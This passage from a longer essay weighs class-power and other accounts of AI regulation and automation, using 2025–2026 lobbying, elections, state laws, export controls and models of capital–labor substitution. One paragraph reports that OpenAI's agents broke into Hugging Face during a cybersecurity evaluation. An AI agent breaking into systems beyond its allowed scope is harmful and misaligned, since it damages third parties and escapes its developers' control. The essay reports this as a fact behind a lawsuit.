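Karl Popper thought Marx's theory was once scientific but had stopped being so. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he grants that Marx made predictions that could be proved wrong, and says that some were. For instance, Marx expected revolution in the most advanced industrial countries, but in 1917 it came in Russia. Popper objects that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the events until they agreed, which made the theory impossible to refute.

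The sociologist Michael Burawoy replied in *Marxism as Science* (1990) using the ideas of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who had revised Popper's views. Lakatos observed that scientists rarely abandon a theory after one failure, but keep its central claims and change the assumptions around them. He considered this legitimate if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and a sign of decay if they only explain away the failures. Burawoy argued that Marxism at its best had passed this test. His main example is Leon Trotsky, who in 1906 explained why workers might take power in backward Russia before they did in the West.

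Lakatos himself had disagreed, saying in a 1973 lecture that Marxism had never successfully predicted a surprising new fact. Trotsky's forecast is a good counterexample, but other Marxists were predicting different things in 1906, and Trotsky also counted on revolutions in western Europe to keep the Russian one alive. When a large school of thought makes many forecasts, one of them will usually turn out to be right. Burawoy picked Trotsky's after the outcome was known, which is the same problem as with the ten technologies.

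Lakatos's test is still useful for judging repairs to the class account. Suppose a class theorist says that India's small farmers survived because subsidies made up for their lack of credit. This implies that small farmers should start losing land where governments withdraw the subsidies and banks still refuse to lend. Researchers could check that prediction, and without it the repair would be little more than an excuse. Similarly, anyone who says that unions raised labor's share of income after 1870 should expect the share to fall when unions decline. Both have fallen in many rich countries since about 1980. This gives the claim some support, although economists have other explanations for the falling share, such as cheaper machines and the growth of very productive firms.

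So Popper's charge is too sweeping. The forecasts about British wages and Asian peasants were definite enough to be tested, and they failed. The class account becomes unfalsifiable when its defenders refuse to accept such results, and supporters of the other three accounts can do the same.

Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts over nearly two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts who explained most events by one big idea, whom he called "hedgehogs", did worse than "foxes", who drew on several ideas and changed their minds more readily. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field, where they knew enough to defend almost any prediction. Whether they were on the left or the right made little difference, so the warning applies to a convinced believer in free markets as much as to a Marxist.

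Simple statistical rules, some of which just extended the recent trend, did better than even the foxes. But most of Tetlock's questions covered roughly the next ten years at most. Ricardo and Marx also extended the trends they had lived through, but much further into the future, and both trends reversed.

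## Whether owners write the rules for AI

Forecasts about the rules for AI can be proved wrong within months, so they are easier to test than Marx's forecasts about wages. The class forecast is that owners will mostly get the rules they want. In *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025), Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue that current AI policy, including the European Union's AI Act, reflects and reinforces the power of capital. Much of their evidence comes from the content of the rules. European data protection law, for example, relies on each user to read and accept a company's terms, though few people can understand them. But a law can suit business even if business did not influence it, so a test of the forecast has to examine how the rules were made.

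The forecast rests on four premises:

1. Owners want roughly the same rules.
2. They have ways to influence governments, such as donations, lobbying, technical expertise and the threat to invest less.
3. These methods work, so policy ends up closer to what owners want than it otherwise would.
4. Workers, voters and other opponents can't match them.

Few people dispute that owners can afford to lobby. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and the largest technology companies spend far more. This spending shows that owners hope to influence the rules, but not whether they succeed. If AI companies want different rules, they may be spending much of the money lobbying against one another.

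### How far governments depend on investors

Offe and Wiesenthal pointed out that owners can also put pressure on a government without organizing, by investing less. According to the theory of the structural dependence of the state, governments must please owners because owners decide how much to invest. The sociologist Fred Block argued in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977) that officials need a growing economy to collect taxes and win elections, so they can't ignore investors.

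AI investment has become large enough to make it plausible that owners write the rules for AI. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. The net contribution was smaller because much of the equipment was imported, but any president would still be reluctant to risk losing that investment.

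In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, the political scientists Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test whether governments really have so little choice. They concluded that a government can divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any way without stopping private investment if it taxes the profits owners spend on themselves but not the profits they reinvest.

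Suppose an owner has $100 in profit and can invest it for a year at 10 percent (the numbers are invented). The table shows how much she can spend on herself after tax:

| Tax | If she spends now | If she invests and spends next year | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| 50% on all profit | $50 | $52.50 | 5% |
| 50% on profit she takes out | $50 | $55 | 10% |
| 50% on profit she takes out, starting next year | $100 | $55 | −45% |

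A 50% tax on all profit halves an owner's reward for investing. If the tax spares reinvested profit, she has as much reason to invest as she would with no tax, and the government still gets half of whatever she eventually takes out. But if the government announces this tax a year ahead, she can have $100 untaxed now or $55 after tax next year, so she'll take the money out before the tax starts. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore think governments may depend on owners while a policy is expected but not yet in force. A reforming government has to survive that period, which may include an election.

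Even if the tax works as intended, an owner who never takes money out pays nothing and keeps control of a growing company, so the tax can redistribute income without changing who makes the decisions. The example also assumes that the owner can't move her money abroad. American law on equipment already resembles the third row of the table, because since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new machines in the year they buy them. A higher tax on AI companies' profits would therefore discourage chip purchases less than one might expect.

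*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion within days of the Democrats winning both chambers of Congress in November 2026. No new rule had come into force, so the timing fits the argument that investors react to the policies they expect. But companies can keep building data centers while their shares fall. Structural dependence also implies that if companies cut their spending in 2027, the new majority will soften its AI bills. If investment fell and Congress tightened the rules anyway, that would count against the theory.

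### 1,779 policy questions

The best-known attempt to measure who influences American policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. According to The Journalist's Resource, they compared the positions of voters and interest groups on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002 with what the government then did. Each issue was a specific policy change that a national survey had asked people about. Gilens and Page estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against the change, and whether the government made it within four years.

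Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people predict policy fairly well on their own, but have almost no effect once affluent people and interest groups are taken into account. The government adopted about 30 percent of proposals whether few or most middle-income people supported them. A proposed change had about an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people favored it, and a 45 percent chance when four in five did. Interest groups also mattered, and business groups had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups such as unions.

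One reply is that rich and middle-income people usually want the same thing. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or about 90 percent. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Bashir (2015) argued that when the two groups' opinions are so similar, Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people.

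These replies make it hard to call the United States an oligarchy on this evidence, but they don't show that middle-income Americans have influence, because people can get what they want by coincidence. An employee who always agrees with her boss gets her way every time, even if her opinion has no effect on the boss's decisions. If AI made the interests of middle-income Americans and the rich diverge, that coincidence would end.

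A more basic problem for the class account is that the study identifies the affluent by income rather than ownership. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, and most of it probably came from work. Many people at this level are doctors and managers, who sell their labor. The finding about business groups is more relevant to owners, but all the preferences the study measured together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in what the government did.

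### When the public isn't watching

Pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, so Gilens and Page's data leave out most technical rules. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied one set of such rules, those on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. He compared France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, using newspaper coverage to measure public attention. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. They had much less control over issues that had become public scandals, such as executive pay.

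Culpepper argues that politicians win few votes by mastering a dull subject, so they rely on managers' expertise and lobbyists. Once voters care about the subject, a politician's opponent can gain by attacking business, and lobbying becomes much less useful. Owners are just as wealthy whether or not voters care, so class power alone can't explain why lobbying works better on issues voters ignore. Individual incentives explain this better, since few people will study a rule that affects each of them only slightly.

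Unity may also help owners less than class theorists expect, because business may have less control over the issues that unite it than over other issues. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith examined issues on which American business had taken a common position. These issues tended to be visible and partisan, and their outcomes followed public opinion and election results.

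Applied to AI, Culpepper's finding implies that companies will lose on data centers that neighbors can see and hear, and win on the wording of audit rules, which get little public attention. To test this fairly, a forecaster has to measure attention to each issue before she knows the outcome. Otherwise she can adjust her estimate of attention to fit the result.

### The 2026 midterms

AI was a prominent issue in the November 2026 US elections. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) also counts 41 local ballot measures on data centers across ten states, 40 of which the industry lost.

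The industry's main tool was the super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not use the money on elections.

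The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the industry mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most Republicans whom either network had backed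 in close races lost. Even Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why a super PAC's win rate can mislead. The cryptocurrency industry's largest network advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favored and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks' defeats are also ambiguous, because Republicans did badly almost everywhere that year and a candidate can lose by four points and still have gained votes from the advertising.

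The results nevertheless count against the premise that opponents can't match the owners. According to Gage, super PACs that want light regulation spent $27.9 million, while those that want more safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. One of the populist groups, the Guardrails Alliance, describes itself as a coalition of workers and activists, and all five of the candidates it targeted lost. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, in the labor-left magazine In These Times, also concludes that the companies and their executives largely lost.

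The evidence is even weaker for the premise that owners want the same rules, since some of the richest people in the AI industry were funding opposite sides. A class theorist can answer that they disagree only about safeguards, and that neither side wants to take the companies away from their shareholders. Early election results give this answer some support. Gioino (2026) reported that California's proposed wealth tax was trailing the day after the election, although billionaires' favored candidates had lost in several states. But if owners agree only on keeping their property, the class account can predict who will own AI and is little help in predicting how governments will regulate it.

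On the individual-incentive account, a handful of companies with billions at stake should beat a public with weak reasons to pay attention. That prediction did poorly in the elections, where voting takes little effort. The account does better on data centers, where the neighbors of a proposed site have a stronger reason to pay attention because they bear the noise, and perhaps a higher electricity bill, themselves.

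Some of the money may have discouraged lawmakers from proposing AI rules, an effect that election results can't show. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that one purpose of the spending was to punish lawmakers who promote state AI rules. If the attack on Bores frightened other legislators, we would expect them to introduce fewer AI bills in 2027 in the states where Leading the Future was most active than in other states.

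### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main demand is a national standard that overrides state laws. The White House and many Republicans in Congress have supported this, and Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026, so the timing favored the industry. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, after seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the ban. Another attempt that November, described in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), also failed.

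President Trump then tried to get the same result without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the steps:

- An executive order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
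- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement under which federal rules would override a state AI law wherever the two conflict.

None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law. By the end of November 2026 Congress had not passed a general ban. An institutional analyst would have expected this, since bills are hard to pass in the Senate and states can make their own laws. The governors' resistance also fits the individual-incentive account, because a ban would have reduced their authority.

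The companies had more success in Colorado. Its AI Act of 2024 was among the broadest state AI laws, and both the Justice Department and Musk's xAI challenged it in court. The state rewrote the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to people affected by AI decisions, and EPIC objected that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The class account predicts such a retreat. Culpepper's account does too, because a statute on automated decisions attracts less attention than a data center.

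In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, a safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and Musk supported. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that Anthropic endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In both states the companies failed to prevent regulation but got a milder law than legislators had first passed, and some owners preferred that law to none.

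In Congress, a compromise has moved away from what Leading the Future wants. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after the election, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. By then her party was about to control the House, while the companies were no weaker than before the election. The timing favors the institutional account, though Trahan may have wanted the change all along.

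### Brussels, a proposed ban and a lawsuit

Owners have done better in the European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024. Documents that Time obtained in 2023 show that OpenAI suggested changes to the draft, and lawmakers adopted some of them. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and in 2026 the Parliament and member governments agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as toys.

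The class account predicts this delay, and so does Culpepper's theory, because few voters follow when a technical regulation takes effect. But the Commission's official reason was that the detailed standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. An institutional analyst could have predicted trouble from the schedule for those standards without considering who wanted the delay. The two explanations imply different outcomes in 2027. If the standards were the real obstacle, the rules should take effect once the standards exist. If owners' influence was decisive, the EU will postpone or weaken the rules again even when companies have everything they need to comply.

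The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is at the other extreme. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. It hasn't become law, but this doesn't favor any of the four accounts, because all of them predicted it and few bills pass anyway. Saxena (2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 less drastic AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, his priority for the next Congress. That bill will be more informative because it would restrict all the leading labs, giving them a common reason to oppose it.

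California's suit against OpenAI is harder for the theory of structural dependence to explain. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California had as much reason as any American government to avoid frightening AI investors, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and the state budget depends heavily on taxes from people who got rich in technology.

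The institutional account predicted such a case somewhere, because American states have attorneys general who can sue without asking the legislature or Congress. The individual-incentive account did too, because suing a well-known defendant brings an elected attorney general publicity. The suit could still fail, however, and a small settlement that left OpenAI's practices unchanged would be much closer to what class theorists expect. Courts have already ruled against bigger companies. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025), which describes AI as a concentration of power in large technology firms, also cites rulings that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising.

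### When officials have their own reasons

The federal government had mostly tried to protect AI companies from regulation until June 2026, when it imposed some of its own. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly rejected licensing. But on June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under the export-control rules. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the department told the company to shut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't determine users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

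The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and the company complied. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the result is licensing in practice. When he wrote in October, the government still hadn't published the framework.

No union had demanded any of this, and Congress hadn't voted on it. It hurt the shareholders of one of the world's most valuable AI companies, along with the businesses that relied on its models. A class theorist who expects governments to act against owners only under pressure from workers or voters wouldn't have predicted it.

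Theda Skocpol, a political sociologist, argued in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) that rulers have to keep order at home and compete with other states abroad, and that both tasks can bring them into conflict with the richest people in their own country. In the 1780s, for example, the French crown was deep in debt from its wars and tried to tax the nobility, which resisted. Block also came to emphasize the interests of the people who run the state. His 1977 article had already argued that officials gain freedom from investors during wars and depressions, when a loss of business confidence matters less or the government keeps the economy going.

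On this view, a government will restrict an AI company if officials think its models threaten national security, even if nobody outside the government asks them to. The June letter fits that prediction well. Institutions help explain its form, because export-control law let a single department act quickly without a new statute. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented", so few people would have expected them from the law alone.

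*Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raises the possibility that security was a pretext for punishing the company. The request to OpenAI counts against this, because a grudge against Anthropic wouldn't explain why the government also restrained its main rival. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request. Without the government's own assessments of the models, outsiders can't tell whether that difference reflects the danger its models posed or the company's relations with the White House.

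The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that the order was difficult to sustain while other companies offered comparable capabilities. The competition account would predict something similar, because a government that stops only one lab sends that lab's customers to its rivals and gains little security.

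Some Marxists would reply that a strong security state protects American capital as a whole, so a government can serve the owning class by restraining one of its members. That may be true, but they could say the same if the government had left Anthropic alone. To make the claim testable, a class theorist would have to say which restrictions the government would refuse to impose. She might predict that the government will never hold back every leading American model at once for longer than a few weeks, however worried its security officials are, because that would hurt AI investors as a whole.

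The unpublished framework is also a good place to look for quiet influence, because a few companies and officials are settling its terms out of view of voters and most legislators. If Culpepper's finding applies, the conditions for releasing a new model should become less strict during 2027 without any public decision to relax them, and the companies should complain about the system less than they did in June.

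## Whether AI takes away workers' bargaining power

During the 2026 fights over AI rules, the US government still lived mostly off taxes on people's work, and AI companies still had to hire. Several writers argue that AI will end both conditions, and that ordinary people will then lose to owners far more often than they do now. The argument has four premises:

1. AI will be able to do nearly all the work that people get paid for. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, finds this hard to deny, given how much money there is in automating everything.
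2. Ordinary people have a share of income and a political voice because somebody needs them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *Intelligence Curse* (2025) holds that states and companies look after people who bring in taxes or profits, or who can threaten their hold on power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that every government so far has needed people as soldiers, police and clerks.
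3. A small minority owns the assets that will replace them. Trammell and Patel supply the figures.
4. Nothing else will protect everyone else's share. In the extreme scenario that Carvalho explores, elites that no longer depend on workers have no reason to support a basic income, and some reason to undo reforms such as public education.

If all four are true, class power will matter more with AI than it did with the power loom. Defenders of the class account could also use this argument to excuse some of its failed forecasts, for example by saying that Marx was wrong about wages because his factories needed workers.

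### A factory that needs no workers

Roemer's corn economy has a farm and a factory that plants seed. To see what automation would change, suppose the factory turns one unit of seed into two in a week without anybody working.

| Total seed | Who owns it | Does the factory need workers? | Days the 995 work | Weekly profit per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | five people | yes | 3 | about 67 |
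| 500 | five people | no | 3 | 100 |
| 3,500 | five people | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 3,500 | five people | no | 3 | 700 |
| 3,500 | everyone equally | no | 0 | 3.5 |

While seed is scarce, the 995 earn a third of a unit a day with or without automation. But with automation they lose the benefit of abundance, which tripled their wage in the original economy. An owner of the automated factory has no reason to hire anyone, so the 995 still earn a third of a unit a day however rich he gets. If each of the five owners eats one unit a week and replants the rest, their 500 units of seed grow to 3,965 after three harvests.

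Ownership also matters much more than before. With 3,500 units of seed, ownership used to make no difference to anyone's working week, but now it determines whether the 995 work three days or none. This is the strongest support the corn economy gives to the class account.

The 995 can't strike either, because nobody employs them. By Wright's definition, the owners no longer exploit them, because the owners get no part of what the 995 produce. Wright used the term "nonexploitative oppression" for cases where the rich gain by keeping others away from an asset but have no use for their labor. He thought this could be worse than exploitation, because an exploiter needs to keep the people he exploits alive.

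So far the 995 still have the farm, but the owners may want its land to grow seed. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. If the factory outbids the villagers for land, a tenant would lose her field, while a villager who owns hers could rent it to the factory for more than she earns by farming it.

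### The elasticity of substitution

Most real machines fall between those in the two factories. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor measures how easily machines replace workers. It is the percentage by which firms increase machines per worker when wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, an elasticity of 0.5 means firms use 5 percent more machines per worker, and an elasticity of 2 means they use 20 percent more.

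Suppose that capital gets 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent, and that the number of machines per worker then grows tenfold.

- With an elasticity of 0.5, extra machines are of little use without extra hands. The return on each machine falls to a hundredth of what it was, relative to the wage. Ten times as many machines at a hundredth of the return earn a tenth as much, relative to labor, and capital's share drops to about 6 percent.
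- With an elasticity of 2, the return falls only to about a third, relative to the wage. Ten times as many machines then earn about three times as much, relative to labor, and capital's share rises to 68 percent.

If the elasticity σ is constant, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income is proportional to (machines per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ). When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the ratio grows without limit as machines accumulate, and capital's share approaches 100 percent.

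| Machines per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as now | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 times | 6% | 40% | 51% | 68% |
| 100 times | 0.7% | 40% | 63% | 87% |
| 10,000 times | under 0.01% | 40% | 81% | 99% |

Trammell and Patel think the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has been below 1 until now. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the American economy. They also note that most inventions save labor, which would be odd if labor were not the bottleneck. Piketty assumed an elasticity above 1, which they think was wrong for the past but will probably be right in the future. Estimates based on tools such as hammers and lathes are of little use for predicting the effects of a robot that could do whatever the person using the tools could do.

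Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 2 and there are 100 times as many machines per worker, labor's share drops from 60 to 13 percent, but the economy is 21 times as large, so the wage is 4.6 times what it was. Pay falls only if machines replace people so completely that the cost of a machine sets a ceiling on wages. If a robot can do a cleaner's job for $5 an hour, employers don't have to pay her more than that, and if next year's model costs $3 an hour, her pay falls to match.

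This weakens the argument's conclusion about living standards, but it doesn't restore workers' leverage. By the same formula, with an elasticity of 2, a general strike would cut output by 84 percent at first, by 24 percent once there were 100 times as many machines per worker, and by 3 percent at 10,000 times as many. Workers could therefore be several times richer than today and have hardly any structural power. With an elasticity of 1 or less, however, a general strike would stop production altogether, no matter how many machines there were.

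### Work that stays human

The elasticity for the whole economy could stay below 1 even if machines did almost everything, as long as people kept wanting something that only humans can supply. Suppose a household buys ten units of goods and ten hours of human care a week, at $10 each. Machines then cut the price of goods to 10 cents. If the household keeps buying the same quantities, it spends $100 of its $101 on care, so nearly all of its money goes to workers.

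The same can happen in the corn economy. If the five owners spent their whole profit of 3,500 units a week on live singing, the other 995 people would earn about three and a half units each, compared with one unit on the farm. Their pay would again rise with the amount of seed.

If people preferred human workers in enough jobs, AI wouldn't take away workers' bargaining power, because labor would still be the bottleneck. Trammell and Patel reply that machines don't have to do every job. The machine's version only has to be close enough that people don't shift their spending to the human one as the machine's gets cheaper. Plenty of patients would prefer a human nurse, but fewer would pay $60 an hour for one if a good machine cost $1. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well want human teachers, but a state that no longer needs educated workers has no incentive to fund schools. Their reply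 is less convincing in a democracy, because parents can vote for school funding.

Even if some work stays human, very few workers might have leverage. Suppose one job in 20 is hard to automate and production stops without it. The people in those jobs would have more structural power than dockers ever had, while workers in the other 19 would have none. Employers would also have a very strong incentive to automate those jobs, and each pay rise would add to it.

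Workers could also act before they lose their leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters can interrupt that progress, at least locally, as they did in the November 2026 ballot measures on data centers. But unless every country did the same, such interruptions would delay the outcome more than change it.

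### Who would get the income

The third premise is the safest. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the public stock that households held in 2023. The next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the poorest half owned 1 percent. If all income came from these shares and averaged $100,000 a household, the poorest half would get about $2,000 each and the top 1 percent about $5.4 million. The economy would have to grow fiftyfold before the poorest half averaged $100,000.

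Many people's main asset is a house, and Trammell and Patel doubt that automation will make ordinary houses much more valuable. Private companies, which include many AI start-ups, have more concentrated ownership than public ones, and their share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

It is less clear which owners would gain in the long run. Natural resources now account for about 5 percent of the world's income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise toward 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet, because land would then be the only scarce thing. Some land is now cheap enough that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

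### Governments that live off oil

A government that can fund itself from oil doesn't need to tax people's work, so it has little financial reason to build schools. Oil states therefore offer some evidence on whether rulers neglect people they don't need. Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than others.

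But governments with similar oil wealth have treated their people very differently. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned just over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

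Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of rebellion. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced one that aimed to overthrow them, and they built clinics and schools to draw support away from it. The comparison is imperfect, because Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and Equatorial Guinea became a major producer only in the 1990s, but Eibl and Hertog also tested the idea on countries around the world. In oil-rich states where an organized movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than in oil states without such a threat, though the results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements did not have this effect, and neither did revolutionary movements in countries without oil, whose rulers could less easily afford both soldiers and schools.

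So people can get a share even when their work isn't needed, if they are organized and threatening enough to rulers. This refutes the simplest form of the second premise, but Drago and Laine already allow that rulers also care about people who can threaten them. The result supports the class account, since it suggests that associational power can survive the loss of structural power.

AI might also take away the threat of revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that surveillance could let governments stop unrest before it starts, and that automated forces would not refuse to fire on a crowd. But AI would also give rulers more to lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ruler has revenue of 100. He can satisfy his people with welfare that costs 10, or repress them for 5 and risk losing the rest. He will choose welfare if that risk is above about 5 percent. If AI multiplies his revenue by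 ten and the costs stay the same, he will choose welfare at any risk above about 0.5 percent. AI could therefore make rulers more generous even while making revolts less likely to succeed, as long as the risk falls by a smaller factor than revenue grows. However, welfare may cost more if people expect more as their country gets richer, and a ruler with perfectly obedient machines may face no risk at all.

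Unlike Oman, Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its public oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per resident. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not. This supports the institutional account. Still, oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian state's revenue, and nearly all Norwegians work in other industries. Norway therefore shows that voters can keep control of a large windfall while the state still needs them. This weakens the argument from lost leverage without refuting it.

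Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country. If AI pushes that share far higher, the three explanations for generosity imply different outcomes for school budgets. If governments pay for schools because they need workers, school budgets should shrink almost everywhere. If institutions protect those budgets, the cuts should come mainly where democracy was already weak. If Eibl and Hertog are right, school budgets should hold up wherever a mass movement could take power.

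### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

The need for soldiers is stronger evidence for the second premise. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries. They found that governments imposed heavy taxes on the rich mainly during and after wars that required mass armies. Britain's top income tax rate rose from about 8 percent in 1914 to 60 percent in 1920, and the American rate rose from 7 to 77 percent during the First World War. Neutral countries such as Sweden, which also had strikes and new voters in those years, raised their top rates much less. Neither the extension of the vote nor high inequality had a comparable effect.

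Scheve and Stasavage explain wartime taxes on the rich by fairness more than by bargaining. When a state conscripts young men who own little, and the war makes some owners richer, voters and politicians accept that the rich should pay more tax in return. British campaigners called this the "conscription of wealth". The argument is weaker when a few specialists with missiles or drones can fight a war. Scheve and Stasavage therefore doubted that such taxes would return, though they did not consider AI that replaces workers.

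But the mass army disappeared from most rich countries decades ago, and public spending on pensions and hospitals kept growing even as top tax rates fell. The need for soldiers seems to explain who paid for the state better than what people got from it. Voters may also find new arguments from fairness, since every fortune will come from capital if nobody has to work. Trammell and Patel note that people resent such fortunes, especially inherited ones, more than fortunes from work.

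### Whether votes would be enough

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made the same point in his reply to Laine, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten). He thinks it fairly likely that democratic governments would survive and tax the owners. Voters who reject wealth taxes today, when capitalism still drives growth, might think differently about "immortal unemployed plutocrats".

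Taxing the rich would be easier because high taxes could no longer discourage anyone from working hard, but harder because owners could move their capital faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but puts all her returns into the other country. At a return of 5 percent a year, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after about eight years. At 100 percent, which Trammell and Patel think an automated economy might reach, it would take about seven months. Robot factories would not need an educated workforce nearby, so almost any country could attract them.

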